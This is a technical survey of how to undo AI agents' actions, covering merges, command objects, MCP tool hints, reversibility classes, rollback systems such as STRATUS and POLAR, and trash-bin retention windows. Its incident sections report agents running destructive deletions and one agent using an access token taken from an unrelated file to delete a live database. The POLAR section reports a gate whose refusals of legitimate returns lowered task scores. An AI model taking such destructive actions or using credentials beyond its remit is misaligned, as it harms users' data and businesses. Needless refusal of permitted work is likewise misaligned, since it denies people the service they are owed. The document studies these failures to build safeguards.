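Shared documents make an agent's mistakes harder to undo. If the agent has its own account and undo is personal, the supervisor's undo command reverses the supervisor's last edit and leaves the agent's mistake. If the agent uses the supervisor's account, the editor may mix both sets of edits in one history. Prakash and Knister's program attaches a label to each action and can select actions by any label. An editor could similarly label each change with the agent and task that produced it, then offer to undo only the changes from that task.

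### When others have changed an agent's file

People often find an agent's mistakes long after the agent has finished, when colleagues have already edited the same files. Waghmare and Sufi compared three ways of restoring a text file in this situation.

One way to undo an agent's edit is to copy the whole original file back. Another is to do this only if nobody has changed the file since the edit. The third is a three-way merge, which uses the original, the version the agent left, and the current file. It finds the agent's edit by comparing the original with the agent's version, and the later work by comparing the agent's version with the current file. It then removes the edit and keeps the later work, as long as the two do not overlap.

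| After the agent's edit | Copy back the whole file | Copy back only if unchanged | Three-way merge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody edited the file | restores the original | restores the original | restores the original |
| Someone edited another paragraph | erases the later work | leaves the file alone | removes the agent's edit and keeps the later work |
| Someone edited the same line | erases the later work | leaves the file alone | leaves the file alone |

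Waghmare and Sufi ran each combination on four versions of the text, with different characters and line endings, and each combination gave the same result on all four. In a fourth scenario, the harness could not save the original beforehand, so it withheld the agent's edit. There were 48 observations in total.

Copying back the whole file restored the original text exactly but always erased any later work. The cautious methods never erased later work, but when they left the file unchanged, the agent's mistake remained and a person had to deal with it.

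The three-way merge does much the same job as an adjusted inverse: it finds where the agent's change is now and reverses it there. It is more practical because it needs only the saved versions of the file. Prakash and Knister's method needs a record of every action since the change, which a harness will not have if a colleague edited the file in their own editor.

Waghmare and Sufi chose these cases to demonstrate particular problems, so the results do not show how often a merge would succeed on real files. They also made the edits one at a time. The tests therefore do not cover what happens when a colleague saves the file after the program checks it but before the program restores it.

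### Later work in Git and databases

Waghmare and Sufi also tested recovery in Git, which programmers use to record versions of a project, and in SQLite, a small database system. They used six tools in 16 scenarios, each with two text variants.

In Git, a saved set of changes is called a commit. The researchers tried to undo the agent's commit by moving the project's history back one step. This worked when the agent's commit was still the latest. But when a contributor had added another commit, going back one step removed the contributor's commit from the history and left the agent's, although the contributor's file was still on the disk. This is the shared budget problem again, since the last commit was no longer the agent's. A check that refused the undo unless the latest commit was the agent's prevented the error.

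Going back one step also failed when the agent's commit completed a merge of two lines of work. The undo restored the files but not the markers Git uses to record an unfinished merge. Someone who looked only at the files would think the undo had succeeded.

In SQLite, the agent created a table, and someone else then added a row to it. Deleting the table returned the database to exactly its original state but also destroyed the new row. Here too, a check for later changes could only block the undo, leaving the table in place.

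Changes to existing rows were easier to reverse selectively. For example, after an agent changes a price from 40 to 45, a conditional reverse update sets it back to 40 only if it is still 45. In the tests, these updates restored the row the agent had changed and preserved later changes to other rows. If someone had changed the same row again, the update found no match and left the newer value in place.

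The database's ROLLBACK command did not help, because the tool made each update permanent before returning its result. An agent or user who waited to check the result before rolling back would have been too late. The conditional update worked only because the test harness had saved the old value before the agent changed it.

### The Revision Absorber

Users also change their minds while an agent is still working. *Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) presents the Revision Absorber, a method for deciding how much of the agent's work to reverse when a new instruction arrives. It sorts actions into four classes.

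| Class | Meaning | Example | What the Absorber does when it rolls back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idempotent | changes nothing outside the agent | reading a file | nothing |
| Reversible | has an exact inverse | creating a file | runs the inverse |
| Compensable | a further action can make up for it | sending an email | runs that action, such as sending a correction |
| Irreversible | has no acceptable remedy | a settled payment | runs a fallback procedure |

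Programmers normally call an action idempotent if doing it twice has the same effect as doing it once. Setting a price to 45 is idempotent in this sense, although it changes the database. Zhai and colleagues use the word only for actions that change nothing.

When the user sends a new instruction, the Absorber checks the agent's compensable and irreversible actions in order from the beginning, calling a language model to judge whether each is compatible with the new instruction. It stops at the first incompatible action. It then reverses or compensates for that action and everything the agent did after it, shortens the context to just before that action, and lets the agent continue with the new instruction. Zhai and colleagues call this earliest-conflict rollback.

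In one test run, an agent planning an event had already sent out a proposal for an indoor dinner when the user asked for an outdoor barbecue. The Absorber kept the eight steps of research and drafting before the proposal, compensated for the proposal, and made a new plan for the rest.

The Absorber chooses a depth for linear rollback, which is different from selective undo. If the agent sends a wrong proposal and then books a photographer the user still wants, the Absorber cancels the booking too, because it came after the proposal. Selective undo would correct the proposal and keep the booking.

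### When earliest-conflict rollback is optimal

Zhai and colleagues prove that their rule gives the lowest total cost of compensation and abandoned work, under three assumptions:

- The part of the history that the agent keeps fits the new instruction if every compensable and irreversible action in it does.
- Rolling back further never reduces the cost of compensation.
- Rolling back further never reduces the amount of abandoned work.

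In the proof, action i is the first that conflicts. The agent has to roll back at least to the point before i, and going back further can only add to the costs, so the best choice is to stop there.

However, the proof compares only different depths of rollback. It leaves out reversing the conflicting action alone, which might cost less. The costs also don't count other people's later work, so a rollback that erased a colleague's changes would look no worse than one that preserved them.

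The first assumption is the most doubtful. It means reading a file or making a reversible change can never conflict with the new instruction. But the agent planning the event may have written a draft that mentions an indoor dinner. Creating a draft is reversible, so the Absorber does not check it, and the wrong draft stays unless the agent corrects it later. In tests where agents had only idempotent and reversible tools, the Absorber and agents that simply continued with the new instruction both had an average quality score of 3.70 out of 5.

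Another problem is that the published algorithm runs inverses and compensations from the oldest action to the newest, whereas linear undo starts with the newest. If an agent creates a file and then renames it, the algorithm first tries to delete the file under its old name, which no longer exists. A working harness would need to reverse the order.

### The StreamBench results

Zhai and colleagues tested the Absorber on StreamBench, a set of three simulated tasks: planning an event, arranging travel, and writing and publishing a report. The main experiment used the model DeepSeek-V3 in 1,008 runs, 144 for each of seven methods. A DeepSeek model scored the results from 1 to 5 in a separate call. The table shows five of the methods.

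| What happened after the new instruction | Average quality | Completed actions discarded |
|---|---|---|
| The agent had known the instruction from the start | 3.79 | 0 |
| The agent reversed everything and started again | 3.17 | 11.41 |
| Revision Absorber | 3.07 | 0.78 |
| The agent continued without rolling back | 2.78 | 0 |
| The agent ignored the instruction | 1.99 | 0 |

The Absorber discarded far fewer actions than starting again, and the difference in quality between the two was small enough to be due to chance. But the Absorber used more computing, about 137,000 tokens (the units of text a model processes) per run, compared with 117,000 for starting again.

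The number of discarded actions was low partly because the new instruction always arrived immediately after the first compensable or irreversible action and contradicted that action. The Absorber therefore had only one action to discard and no later work to lose. Zhai and colleagues varied the timing only in simulations that replaced the language model with a fixed program. In those simulations, when the instruction arrived after all the compensable and irreversible actions, the Absorber discarded 2.10 actions on average, compared with 7.67 for starting again.

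The gain in quality also depended on the model. With Claude Haiku 4.5, the Absorber scored 2.07, ignoring the instruction scored 2.08, and starting again scored 2.48. Zhai and colleagues write that the order of the methods stayed the same on this model, but their figures contradict this. They also suggest that rollback can improve an agent's results only if the agent is good at making a new plan.

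### Restoring the shared settings file

Suppose the agent in the release example raised the number of servers in a shared settings file from two to four, and a colleague then corrected the support address on another line. The team now wants to go back to two servers and keep the corrected address.

With the script model, the harness would start from the original file and repeat only the colleague's edit. It probably has no record of that edit as an action, but it can work out the change by comparing the agent's version with the current file. With the inverse model, it would check that the number of servers is still four and change it to two. Both methods give the right file here, and so does a three-way merge. If the colleague had changed the number of servers to six, the harness should stop and prompt the user, because it cannot determine whether the colleague wanted six regardless of the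 agent's change or was adding two to the agent's four.

The Revision Absorber would handle the file differently, because it rolls back only to the first action that conflicts with the user's new instruction. If the instruction concerned the price, that action would be the email to customers. The agent edited the settings file before it sent the email, so that edit would stay. Even if the instruction were to use two servers, the Absorber would not check the file, because it treats file edits as reversible. The agent would have to notice the wrong number when it continued. If a rollback did go back as far as the file edit, the harness would still need a merge to protect the colleague's line.

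Some conflicts do not show up in the text. Suppose the colleague had instead reduced the memory for each server because four servers would share the work. The two edits are on separate lines, so a merge would succeed and leave two servers with too little memory, and the harness would report a successful undo. To catch the problem, someone has to know why the colleague made the change.

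## The command pattern and agents' tool calls

To undo an action by applying its inverse, a program has to store the action together with a way to reverse it. Programmers usually do this with the command pattern, a standard code design that represents each action as an object. An agent's tool call resembles such an object, but it usually doesn't include a way to reverse the action.

### How a command object works

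In programming, an object bundles data with the operations that work on it. A command object holds an action, its target and its arguments. Its execute operation carries out the action, and its unexecute operation reverses it. Bertrand Meyer's textbook *Object-Oriented Software Construction* (1988) appears to contain the first published account of multi-level undo built this way. *Design Patterns* (1994), by Gamma, Helm and colleagues, made the technique widely known.

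Suppose the agent in the release example changes a product's price from 40 to 45. A command object for this change could look as follows:

```
object SetPrice(database, product, new_price)

    execute:
        old_price = database.read(product)
        database.write(product, new_price)

    unexecute:
        database.write(product, old_price)
```

The order of the two lines under "execute" matters because the old price can't be recovered after the write. By then the database contains 45, and the command's arguments are only the product and the number 45. The same command would also have turned 30 or 60 into 45. If the programmer swapped the lines, the object would save 45 as the old price and undo would change nothing.

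Another part of the program, called the invoker, runs the commands and keeps them on a stack:

```
run(command):
    command.execute()
    stack.push(command)

undo:
    command = stack.pop()
    command.unexecute()
```

The invoker works with any object that offers the two operations, so it contains no code about prices or databases. A programmer can add a new kind of command by writing its unexecute operation, without changing the invoker. Programmers can also combine several commands into one larger command, which undoes its parts in reverse order.

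Some commands have nothing to undo. Gamma and colleagues give the example of changing text to a font it already has. They add a third operation that reports whether a command is reversible. The program calls it while running because the result can depend on the document's current state.

### What a tool call leaves out

The agent's tool call for the same change contains a name, such as set_price, and two arguments, the product and 45. The harness can store this call, show it to a user and run it again. In these respects, the call works like a command object with only an execute operation.

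The tool's description usually explains what the tool does and what arguments it takes, but does not name a call that would reverse it. The reply usually confirms that the call succeeded, but does not include the old price. A developer could fix this for one tool by making the harness read and save the price before each change. But agents often use tools from many different companies, and somebody has to work out what to save for each tool and how to restore it.

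A harness may be unable to detect whether a call took effect. *UndoBench* (2026), a set of tests of how agents recover from faults, describes a payment service that charges a customer just before the connection drops. The agent receives only a timeout error. If the harness treats timeouts as failures, it leaves this charge off the stack. If it treats them as successes, a later undo may refund a charge that never happened. The problem seldom arises in a drawing program, because the program contains both the invoker and the document.

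### The hints in the Model Context Protocol

Agents get many of their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting agents to other software. A program that offers tools is a server, and the software that calls them for the agent is a client. Since March 2025, servers have been able to attach four hints to each tool. A post on the project's blog (Model Context Protocol maintainers, 2026) gives an example of how a client might use each hint.

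| Hint | What it means when true | Value if missing | What a client might do when true |
|---|---|---|---|
| read-only | the tool changes nothing | false | skip the confirmation |
| destructive | the tool may do more than add things | true | show a warning first |
| idempotent | repeating the same call has no further effect | false | retry after a failure |
| open-world | the tool deals with outside people or systems | true | treat its output with suspicion |

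The missing values are deliberately cautious. A client should assume that a tool without hints can change things, destroy things and reach outsiders.

None of the hints describes how to undo a call. A tool that sets prices is idempotent, and it is destructive because it overwrites the old price. It has the same hints whether or not the database keeps old prices. A tool for sending email only adds a message, so it can truthfully carry the hint "not destructive", although the message can't be undone once recipients have read it. Waghmare and Sufi note that the hints do not directly declare an inverse, who has the authority to restore the old state, the cost of compensation, or how long restoration remains possible (the retention window).

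A server can also give false hints, such as describing a tool as read-only when it deletes the user's files. The specification therefore requires clients to distrust hints unless they come from trusted servers. Justin Spahr-Summers, one of the protocol's creators, wondered during the original review how a client could use information it could not trust. Many servers provide no hints.

The maintainers argue that if a new annotation is useful only when it is true, it belongs in software that can enforce it rather than in a hint. By this test, a tool's inverse should not be declared in a hint, because a harness that relied on a false declaration could allow a change that nobody can reverse. A company that runs both the server and the client can already add its own field naming an inverse, but ordinary clients would ignore it.

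### Reversibility classes

Waghmare and Sufi propose describing recovery directly, by sorting tool calls into five classes. A registry lists the class of each of 536 tools on 20 MCP servers.

| Class | What recovery takes | A tool with this label in the registry |
|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | nothing, because the call changes nothing | reading from a database |
| R1, restorable | the agent can write back a recorded earlier state, and no outsider has seen the change | making a commit in Git |
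| R2, compensable | a known further action reaches an acceptable state at a bounded cost | creating a database table |
| R3, hard to recover | a person, an outside process or unbounded effort | resetting the changes prepared for a Git commit |
| R4, irreversible | no action can recall the effect or make up for it | changing rows in a database |

Changing database rows is labeled R4 because the registry starts with the class for a tool's broadest effect, and this tool can overwrite or delete rows without saving them. The label applies even though the conditional update in Waghmare and Sufi's own tests put an old price back. A company can lower the class to R1 if its harness saves the earlier state first. The company must declare what the harness saves, how to restore it and how long the copy lasts. If the harness can't confirm the copy before the call, the original class applies. This rule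 serves the same purpose as the line in the command object that saves the old price. The classifier only checks for the confirmation, so the company has to build the backup itself.

The class can also depend on the call's arguments. For example, a file-editing tool may have an option to preview a change without making it, and the registry's rules can give calls that use this option a lower class.

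Of the 536 tools, 333 have the label R0. Of the other 203, the registry labels 115 irreversible and only 31 restorable. These figures describe one collection of tools and do not show how often agents take irreversible actions.

To compare the registry with the MCP hints, Waghmare and Sufi translated the hints into classes. A tool with a read-only hint gets R0, and any other open-world tool gets R4. The remaining tools get R3 if they are destructive and R1 if they are not. Of the 481 tools with comparable hints, 363 got the same class as in the registry, 85 got a higher one and 33 got a lower one. All 13 R2 tools in this group got a different class, because no combination of hints can express compensation. Ten tools that the registry labels R4 had a read-only hint.

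The evidence for the registry's labels is too weak to show which side is right in most of these cases. Waghmare and Sufi drafted and audited the registry with AI help. Sufi then reviewed 150 tools and rated 148, mostly by approving batches of ratings that an AI system had proposed. Only 75 of his ratings matched the registry; 67 were higher and six were lower. He agreed with only one of the 31 R1 labels, which stand for exact restoration. Waghmare and Sufi say that the matches do not measure accuracy and that some differences came from assumptions about who might have seen a change. An independent review would need several people to rate the tools without seeing one another's answers or an AI system's suggestions.

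Even a careful reviewer may be unable to give a tool one correct class. Waghmare and Sufi typed drafts into web pages, closed the tabs and tried to get the text back. Reopening the tab restored an unsaved draft in a plain text box in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari. All three browsers lost an unsaved draft in a rich text editor. All three recovered the draft if the page had saved it locally after every keystroke. The tool call was "close tab" each time, so no one could have predicted the result from its name and arguments.

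### Letting a model write the inverse

An early attempt to supply the missing unexecute operation used the language model itself. *GoEX* (Patil, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) presents a harness for agents whose users check the results of actions instead of approving each one beforehand. The paper argues that results are often easier to judge than proposed code, but that checking them afterward is safe only if users can reverse a bad result or limit the damage.

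When an agent calls an online service, GoEX looks in a table for a matching reverse call. If the table has none, GoEX prompts the model to write one and later records whether the reversal worked. Patil and colleagues describe this as allowing the model to be wrong "at most once". Developers can also fill in the table themselves and restrict the agent to calls they know how to reverse.

Matching an action with its inverse takes more than pairing tool names. Patil and colleagues point out that "delete a Slack message" is not a complete inverse of "send a Slack message", because the reverse call may also need to specify how many messages to delete. Even a single failed reversal can be unacceptable if it was meant to recover a customer's only copy of something.

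For databases, GoEX offers a choice between two methods:

- With reversal, the model receives the original operation and the database's schema, which describes the tables without their contents. It writes an operation to undo the change.
- With versioning, GoEX leaves the database transaction open until the user accepts the change or rolls it back. This gives a guaranteed undo and avoids the problem in Waghmare and Sufi's tests, where the tool had already made the change permanent. However, other users may have to wait for the transaction to finish.

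Reversal can fail for the price change because neither the operation nor the schema contains the old price of 40. GoEX tests the model's inverse, but on a small substitute database that the model also writes. If the model invents an old price of 30 for the test database and writes an inverse that restores 30, the test passes, but the real undo sets the price to 30 instead of 40. A harness can prevent this by reading the real price before the change, as the command object does.

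For files, GoEX can copy the folder into an isolated container, run the action and its inverse there, and compare the result with the original. It can also use Git to keep old versions. Where no undo exists, as with email, GoEX limits which accounts the agent can use. For example, it gives the agent access to Slack if the user's request contains the word "slack". This keeps the agent away from the user's bank account, but a message can still go to the wrong person on Slack. Patil and colleagues don't measure how often the model's inverses work.

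### Recording each action on a stack

*STRATUS* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2025), a system for repairing cloud services, comes closer to the original pattern. One agent detects a failure, a second diagnoses it, a third tries to fix it, and a fourth undoes the fix if it fails. The undo agent reverses the actions recorded in a stack, from newest to oldest.

Each entry on the stack contains a command, the kind of resource it changed, and that resource's earlier state. This works well in Kubernetes, software that runs programs across many machines. Operators describe the state they want, such as three copies of a web server, and Kubernetes keeps adjusting the system to match. To undo a change, the agent gives Kubernetes the earlier description, so nobody has to write a separate inverse for each kind of change.

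STRATUS allows only actions that have an undo operation. Its tools reject destructive commands or replace them with recoverable ones. For example, they move a file to a backup disk instead of deleting it.

The system groups up to 20 commands into a transaction and then decides whether to keep the result. It measures the severity of the failure as a weighted sum:

severity = w₁ × alerts + w₂ × broken service guarantees + w₃ × unhealthy machines

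STRATUS keeps the changes if the severity after the transaction is no higher than before, and otherwise undoes them all. In one of Chen and colleagues' examples, severity rises from 15 to 22 during an upgrade and ends at 11, so STRATUS keeps the upgrade. In another, severity rises from 15 to 24 and then to 30, so the undo agent returns the system to a severity of 15.

Chen and colleagues prove that under this rule the severity at the end of a transaction never exceeds the severity when the system first detected the failure. If STRATUS keeps a transaction's result, severity has not risen, and if it undoes the result, severity returns to its value before the transaction. No transaction therefore ends with higher severity than it started with, however many are run. The proof assumes that undo restores the earlier state exactly and that only one agent changes the system at a time. It also doesn't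 cover severity during a transaction, when customers may experience the temporary rise to 22 or 30.

Chen and colleagues tested the value of undo on 13 repair problems from a benchmark called AIOpsLab, using the model GPT-4o.

| What the system did after a failed repair | Problems solved | Average time | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| undid it and tried again | 9 of 13 | 812 seconds | $0.88 |
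| tried again without undoing it | 3 of 13 | 1,222 seconds | $0.93 |
| stopped | 2 of 13 | 73 seconds | $0.16 |

Retrying without undo solved only one more problem than stopping did. Chen and colleagues explain that failed repairs make the system harder to fix. STRATUS solved 69.2 per cent of the problems, and the best comparison agent solved 46.2 per cent.

On 18 problems from another benchmark, ITBench, STRATUS solved half and the comparison agent solved 9.2 per cent. This result is weaker evidence of the ability to repair faults, because in eight of the problems the faults disappeared when the agent restarted the affected programs. A restart would not fix a lasting fault, such as a wrong setting. Both benchmarks use emulated cloud systems. *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026), a survey of the field, notes that the evidence for rollback and similar safeguards comes mainly from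 code repositories and testbeds.

The lock that prevents simultaneous changes applies only to STRATUS's own agents, so if a human engineer changed the same resource during a transaction, an undo could erase the engineer's change. Chen and colleagues also acknowledge that perfect undo is difficult when an action affects an application's own data or an outside system, and that their rules may miss some destructive commands.

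Whether STRATUS undoes the right changes also depends on how accurately it measures severity. Software can count the alerts that a cloud failure sets off, but a wrong price in a working database sets off no alerts, so STRATUS would keep the change.

### Searching for an inverse before the call

STRATUS prepares for undo and carries it out if a repair fails. POLAR (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026), a later system, only checks whether a tool call seems to have an inverse, and blocks the call if it finds none. It uses a hand-written ontology, a structured list of how each tool's effects relate to other tools. Each entry has a weight w, between 0 and 1, that records its author's confidence in it.

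| Relation in the ontology | Score | Example |
|---|---|---|
| another tool exactly reverses the action | w | none among the airline tools |
| the same tool can reverse it while a condition holds | w, or 0 if the condition fails | changing the bags on a reservation |
| another action makes up for it at some loss | w × (1 − loss) | rebooking after a cancellation |
| it uses up something irreplaceable | 0 | spending a single-use certificate |
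| it reaches someone outside | 0 | emailing a certificate |

Rebooking compensates for a cancellation but doesn't fully reverse it, because the new reservation has a different number. If the author's confidence is 0.95 and the loss is 0.1, the score is 0.95 × (1 − 0.1) = 0.855.

Before a call that would change something, POLAR reads the current state from the database and searches the ontology for a sequence of actions that would reverse the call. The sequence's score is that of its lowest-scoring step, so one irreversible step makes the score 0. POLAR blocks the call if it finds no complete sequence or the score is below 0.80. It doesn't use a language model for this decision, and it records the reason for each refusal so people can inspect it.

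Kang and colleagues tested POLAR on simulated customer-service tasks for an airline, a shop and a telephone company. They attempted 150 runs with each method for each of the 18 combinations of six models and three domains. The average task score rose with POLAR in only eight combinations. It helped most with weaker models on the airline tasks. Qwen3-8B's score on those tasks, for example, rose from 0.351 to 0.462 out of 1, while the stronger Qwen3.5-27B's fell from 0.660 to 0.541.

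The largest loss came in the shop, where gpt-oss-120B fell from 0.455 to 0.213. POLAR often blocked returns and exchanges because they affect the outside world, although they can be what a customer wants. Kang and colleagues consider this a plausible cause of the loss. A gate that checks only whether an action has an inverse cannot distinguish correct irreversible actions from mistaken ones.

The airline gains may come from refusing changes rather than from searching for inverses. The airline ontology contains no exact inverses, so when Kang and colleagues restricted POLAR to exact inverses, it refused nearly every change. That version improved the score by 0.087, compared with 0.080 for the full version in the same set of experiments. They conclude that the results do not show a benefit beyond cautious refusal. Nobody labelled the blocked calls as harmful or harmless, so the scores also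 do not measure how much damage POLAR prevented.

A different threshold would also change what POLAR allows. Of the airline calls for which the search found at least one possible inverse, only 36.6 per cent had one that scored 0.80 or more, but all had one that scored at least 0.50.

POLAR never runs the inverses it finds. An ontology could correctly state that a second call to set_price reverses the first, but the second call needs the old price. Preparing an undo therefore requires finding the right tool and having the harness save the data for its arguments.

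### Why shell commands resist the pattern

A drawing program offers a fixed set of commands, so its programmers can write and test an unexecute operation for each one before release. A shell tool takes any text that the operating system accepts, so it can carry out an unlimited number of actions, and no single unexecute operation can reverse them all.

The text of a command that starts a script may not reveal the script's effects, which can depend on the files it finds, the date, or instructions it downloads. Reading the script first helps in simple cases, but no method can determine in advance what every possible program will do.

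Even harmless commands can be hard to recognise. Waghmare and Sufi warn that a database query beginning with SELECT, the keyword for reading data, may call a function that changes something. They therefore recommend rules that match specific forms known to be safe, rather than dangerous words. Their classifier assigns R4 to any call it does not recognise.

Developers can avoid the problem by giving the agent a closed set of commands. *Rebooting Microreboot* (2026) describes agents that repair online services with only seven basic operations. A planning agent combines these into a proposed repair, which a separate program checks before anything runs. If the program rejects it, the agent receives the reason and can try again, up to three times. Because the agent cannot propose any action outside the seven, the system's safety does not depend on the agent choosing well.

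The disadvantage is that the agent can't do anything the developers did not foresee. An agent that repairs a known kind of service may rarely need to, but a coding agent regularly has to run unfamiliar programs and would be much less useful without a shell. For this kind of work, taking a checkpoint of the whole workspace is more practical than writing an inverse for every command.

An agent with a shell can also bypass tools that support undo. Suppose the release agent has a set_price tool that saves the old price, but the agent instead changes the price by running a database program from the shell. The harness puts nothing on the stack, so the team's undo command skips the change they want to reverse. To prevent this, the developer has to keep the database password out of the shell, so that the agent can only change a price through set_price.

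## Trash bins and soft deletion

Soft deletion moves data out of sight, or marks it as deleted, and keeps it recoverable until the retention window ends. It doesn't require the user or the agent to plan ahead, but it protects only against deletions made through the software that provides it.

### How deleted data stays recoverable

When a user deletes a document on the desktop, the operating system moves it to the trash bin, a special folder, and records where it came from so that it can be moved back. The contents stay on the disk until the user empties the bin or an automatic purge removes old items. The Apple Lisa had an on-screen wastebasket in 1983, the Macintosh had its Trash a year later, and Microsoft introduced the Recycle Bin with Windows 95.

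Databases often use a flag instead. Suppose a shop's product table has a column called deleted_at:

| Product | Price | deleted_at |
|---|---|---|
| lamp | 45 | (empty) |
| chair | 80 | 3 May |

To soft-delete a chair from a store's catalog, a program writes a date in the deletion column of the chair's row and leaves the row in place. Ordinary searches skip rows with a deletion date, so customers no longer see the chair. Clearing the date brings it back. If the date is still there when the retention window ends, a scheduled job permanently removes the row.

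With this method, programmers have to include the condition on deleted_at in every search, or deleted products will reappear in the results. Restoring a row can also conflict with later changes. If a colleague has since added a new chair under the same product number, somebody has to decide which product keeps the number.

Some storage services keep old versions of every file. When versioning is on in Amazon's S3, an ordinary deletion puts a marker on top of the earlier versions, and removing the marker restores the file. Unlike a trash bin, versioning also protects against overwriting. If an agent replaces a report with an empty one, no file goes to the bin, but the old report is still saved as an earlier version.

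The time allowed for recovering deleted items varies widely. Gmail and Google Drive normally purge their trash after 30 days. Microsoft's OneDrive allows 30 days for personal accounts and usually 93 for work accounts. Railway, a company that hosts programs and databases, allows 48 hours.

### Deleting without passing through the bin

When a person drags a file to the trash, the desktop's file manager moves it there. Shell commands such as rm on Unix and Remove-Item and rmdir on Windows don't involve the file manager and delete directly. Since many agents work through a shell, their deletions usually skip the trash.

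Docker, which sells software for isolating agents, describes a case in which Claude ran this command during routine maintenance:

```
rm -rf tests/ patches/ plan/ ~/
```

The first three names are project folders, but the last stands for the user's entire home directory. The developer lost documents, family photos and stored passwords. In *CRITICAL BUG*, a post on Google's developer forum, a user of the coding agent Antigravity quotes the agent's explanation that the command prompt had deleted personal folders without sending them to the Recycle Bin.

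Another user lost files from the Desktop and Documents folders after Cursor's agent ran Remove-Item and then rmdir. A reply in the forum thread *Cursor Agent Completely Wiped My C* recommends that the user stop writing to the disk and try recovery software. Recovery sometimes works because deletion may only mark the files' space as free. The chances are usually low on solid-state drives, because the operating system sends the drive a list of unused areas, which the drive can then erase.

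The reply also suggests checking OneDrive's recycle bin. OneDrive keeps copies of synchronised folders on Microsoft's servers. When a file disappears from one of these folders, OneDrive moves its copy to an online bin, whether the user clicked "delete" or an agent ran a shell command. A file that skipped the computer's bin can therefore still be recoverable from the server.

Online services also have ways to bypass the trash. Gmail's application programming interface (API), the set of requests other programs use to operate it, has one request that moves a message to the trash and another that deletes it immediately. The delete button in Gmail moves a message to the trash, but an agent uses whichever request the developer built into its tool.

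### How long the window needs to be

A simple model shows how the retention window relates to the time people take to notice a deletion. Suppose these delays follow an exponential distribution with mean m. This means that a mistake nobody has noticed yet is equally likely to come to light on any given day, however old it is. A window of length W then catches this share of mistakes:

share caught = 1 − e^(−W/m)

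| Average delay | 2-day window | 30-day window | 90-day window |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 86% | almost 100% | almost 100% |
| 10 days | 18% | 95% | almost 100% |
| 60 days | 3% | 39% | 78% |

These numbers are illustrative, and the average delays are assumed, not measured. Whether a window is long enough depends on how soon people notice mistakes. A 30-day window is ample if they take ten days on average, but if they take 60, it expires before they notice most mistakes.

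If the time before someone notices a mistaken deletion is exponentially distributed with an average of m days, a trash bin that keeps files for W days misses a share e^(−W/m) of mistakes. Doubling the window therefore squares the share missed. With an average delay of 60 days, a 30-day window misses 61 per cent of mistakes and a 60-day window misses 37 per cent. Catching 95 per cent requires a window about three times the average delay, or 180 days in this example.

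Real delays probably vary more than the model assumes. Customers complain within minutes when a live database disappears, but nobody may look for an old contract until a dispute arises. Suppose the delay averages one day for half of all deletions and 60 days for the other half, giving an overall average of 30.5 days.

| Window | Share caught if one distribution fits all deletions | Share caught with the two kinds |
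|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 63% | 70% |
| 60 days | 86% | 82% |

With two kinds of deletion, the 30-day window works better than the simple model predicts, but extending it helps less because nearly all the remaining mistakes are ones that people notice slowly.

The window also has to leave people time to act. A 48-hour window that starts on Friday afternoon ends on Sunday afternoon, so a team that finds the problem on Monday morning is too late. This matters for agents because they can keep working through a weekend when nobody is checking.

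### PocketOS and Railway

In April 2026 an agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses. Railway hosted the database on a volume, which is a virtual disk. *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, by PocketOS's founder, Crane, reports that the agent was Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and that it was working in a separate test environment. It found that some login details did not match and tried to fix the problem by deleting a volume.

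The agent made the request with an access token (a stored key that identifies the user to Railway) that it took from an unrelated file. Crane had created the token to manage web domains and did not know that it could also delete volumes. The deletion took nine seconds. When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent said it had guessed that the deletion would affect only the test environment. The agent wrote this explanation after the event, so it is weak evidence of what led to the request.

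The same deletion made in Railway's dashboard, the web page where customers manage their projects, could have been undone for 48 hours. Railway's own account, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, confirms that the API deleted volumes immediately, with no way to undo the deletion.

A customer had run into the same gap eleven days earlier, apparently without an agent. *Postgress volume lost* (antjanlaban, 2026), a post on Railway's forum, describes trying to repair a database that would not start because two volumes were attached in the same place. The customer used the API to delete one of them, which turned out to hold the live data. A Railway employee replied that the dashboard queues a deleted volume and emails the customer a restoration link, while the API skips both steps. The employee offered no way to recover the data.

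According to Crane, Railway stored PocketOS's backups in the same volume as the database, and the newest one he could use was three months old. He restored it, but all bookings from the last three months were missing. On Saturday, people arrived to collect cars and the rental businesses had no record of them. Crane spent the day helping to reconstruct bookings from payment records, calendars and confirmation emails. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell him whether it could recover the database.

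On 27 April Crane announced that Railway had recovered the data, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026). PC Gamer describes the recovered copy as a more recent backup. Abdelwahab writes that the API call had also deleted the entries for the backups, so the backups looked unavailable in the dashboard. He adds that Railway keeps disaster backups of all customers' data at another site, but he does not specify which copy the company restored. It is therefore unclear whether the ordinary backups survived or Railway could recover the data only from a copy elsewhere.

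Railway then made API deletions wait 48 hours, as dashboard deletions do, and delayed backup deletion too. It also promised to review how customers choose a token's permissions. Crane complains that every token had full powers. Abdelwahab replies that narrower tokens existed, but that the process did not make it obvious which one to pick.

The new window would have been long enough for PocketOS, since Crane contacted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes. An immediate undo would also have avoided a merge, because the recovered database lacked any bookings made while PocketOS ran on the old backup.

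### Backups within reach of the same deletion

Git keeps a project's earlier versions in a hidden folder, normally inside the project. This protects against a bad edit, but a command that deletes everything in the project can delete those versions too.

A developer reported such a loss on Reddit in 2026, in a post that has since disappeared. According to TechRadar's *'I broke something'*, the developer had asked an agent running in Claude Code to repair some software for analysing stock options. The agent was supposed to work on copies and leave the original files alone. Ten of the eleven repair jobs went without problems. The last involved replacing an old test copy that contained 614 junctions.

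A junction is a Windows folder that looks ordinary but opens to the files in another location. A program that cleans up a test copy should remove the junction and leave those files alone. In this case the cleanup followed the junctions and deleted the files they pointed to. It removed about 55,550 files in under two minutes, including 48,218 from the live project.

The cleanup also deleted Git's stored file contents and history. Git's index, which lists the project's files, survived, so Git could still list thousands of file names but could not restore the files. The developer knew about the mistake at once because the agent reported it, but TechRadar mentions no successful recovery. Reddit users recommended keeping a copy on a remote service such as GitHub, which a local cleanup would not have touched.

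The numbers come from one person's account. A separate report by another user, *Critical Data Loss Issue in Codex App for Windows*, describes the loss of about 240 gigabytes after the user redirected personal folders from one drive to another. On such a computer, a file's path may not show where the file is stored.

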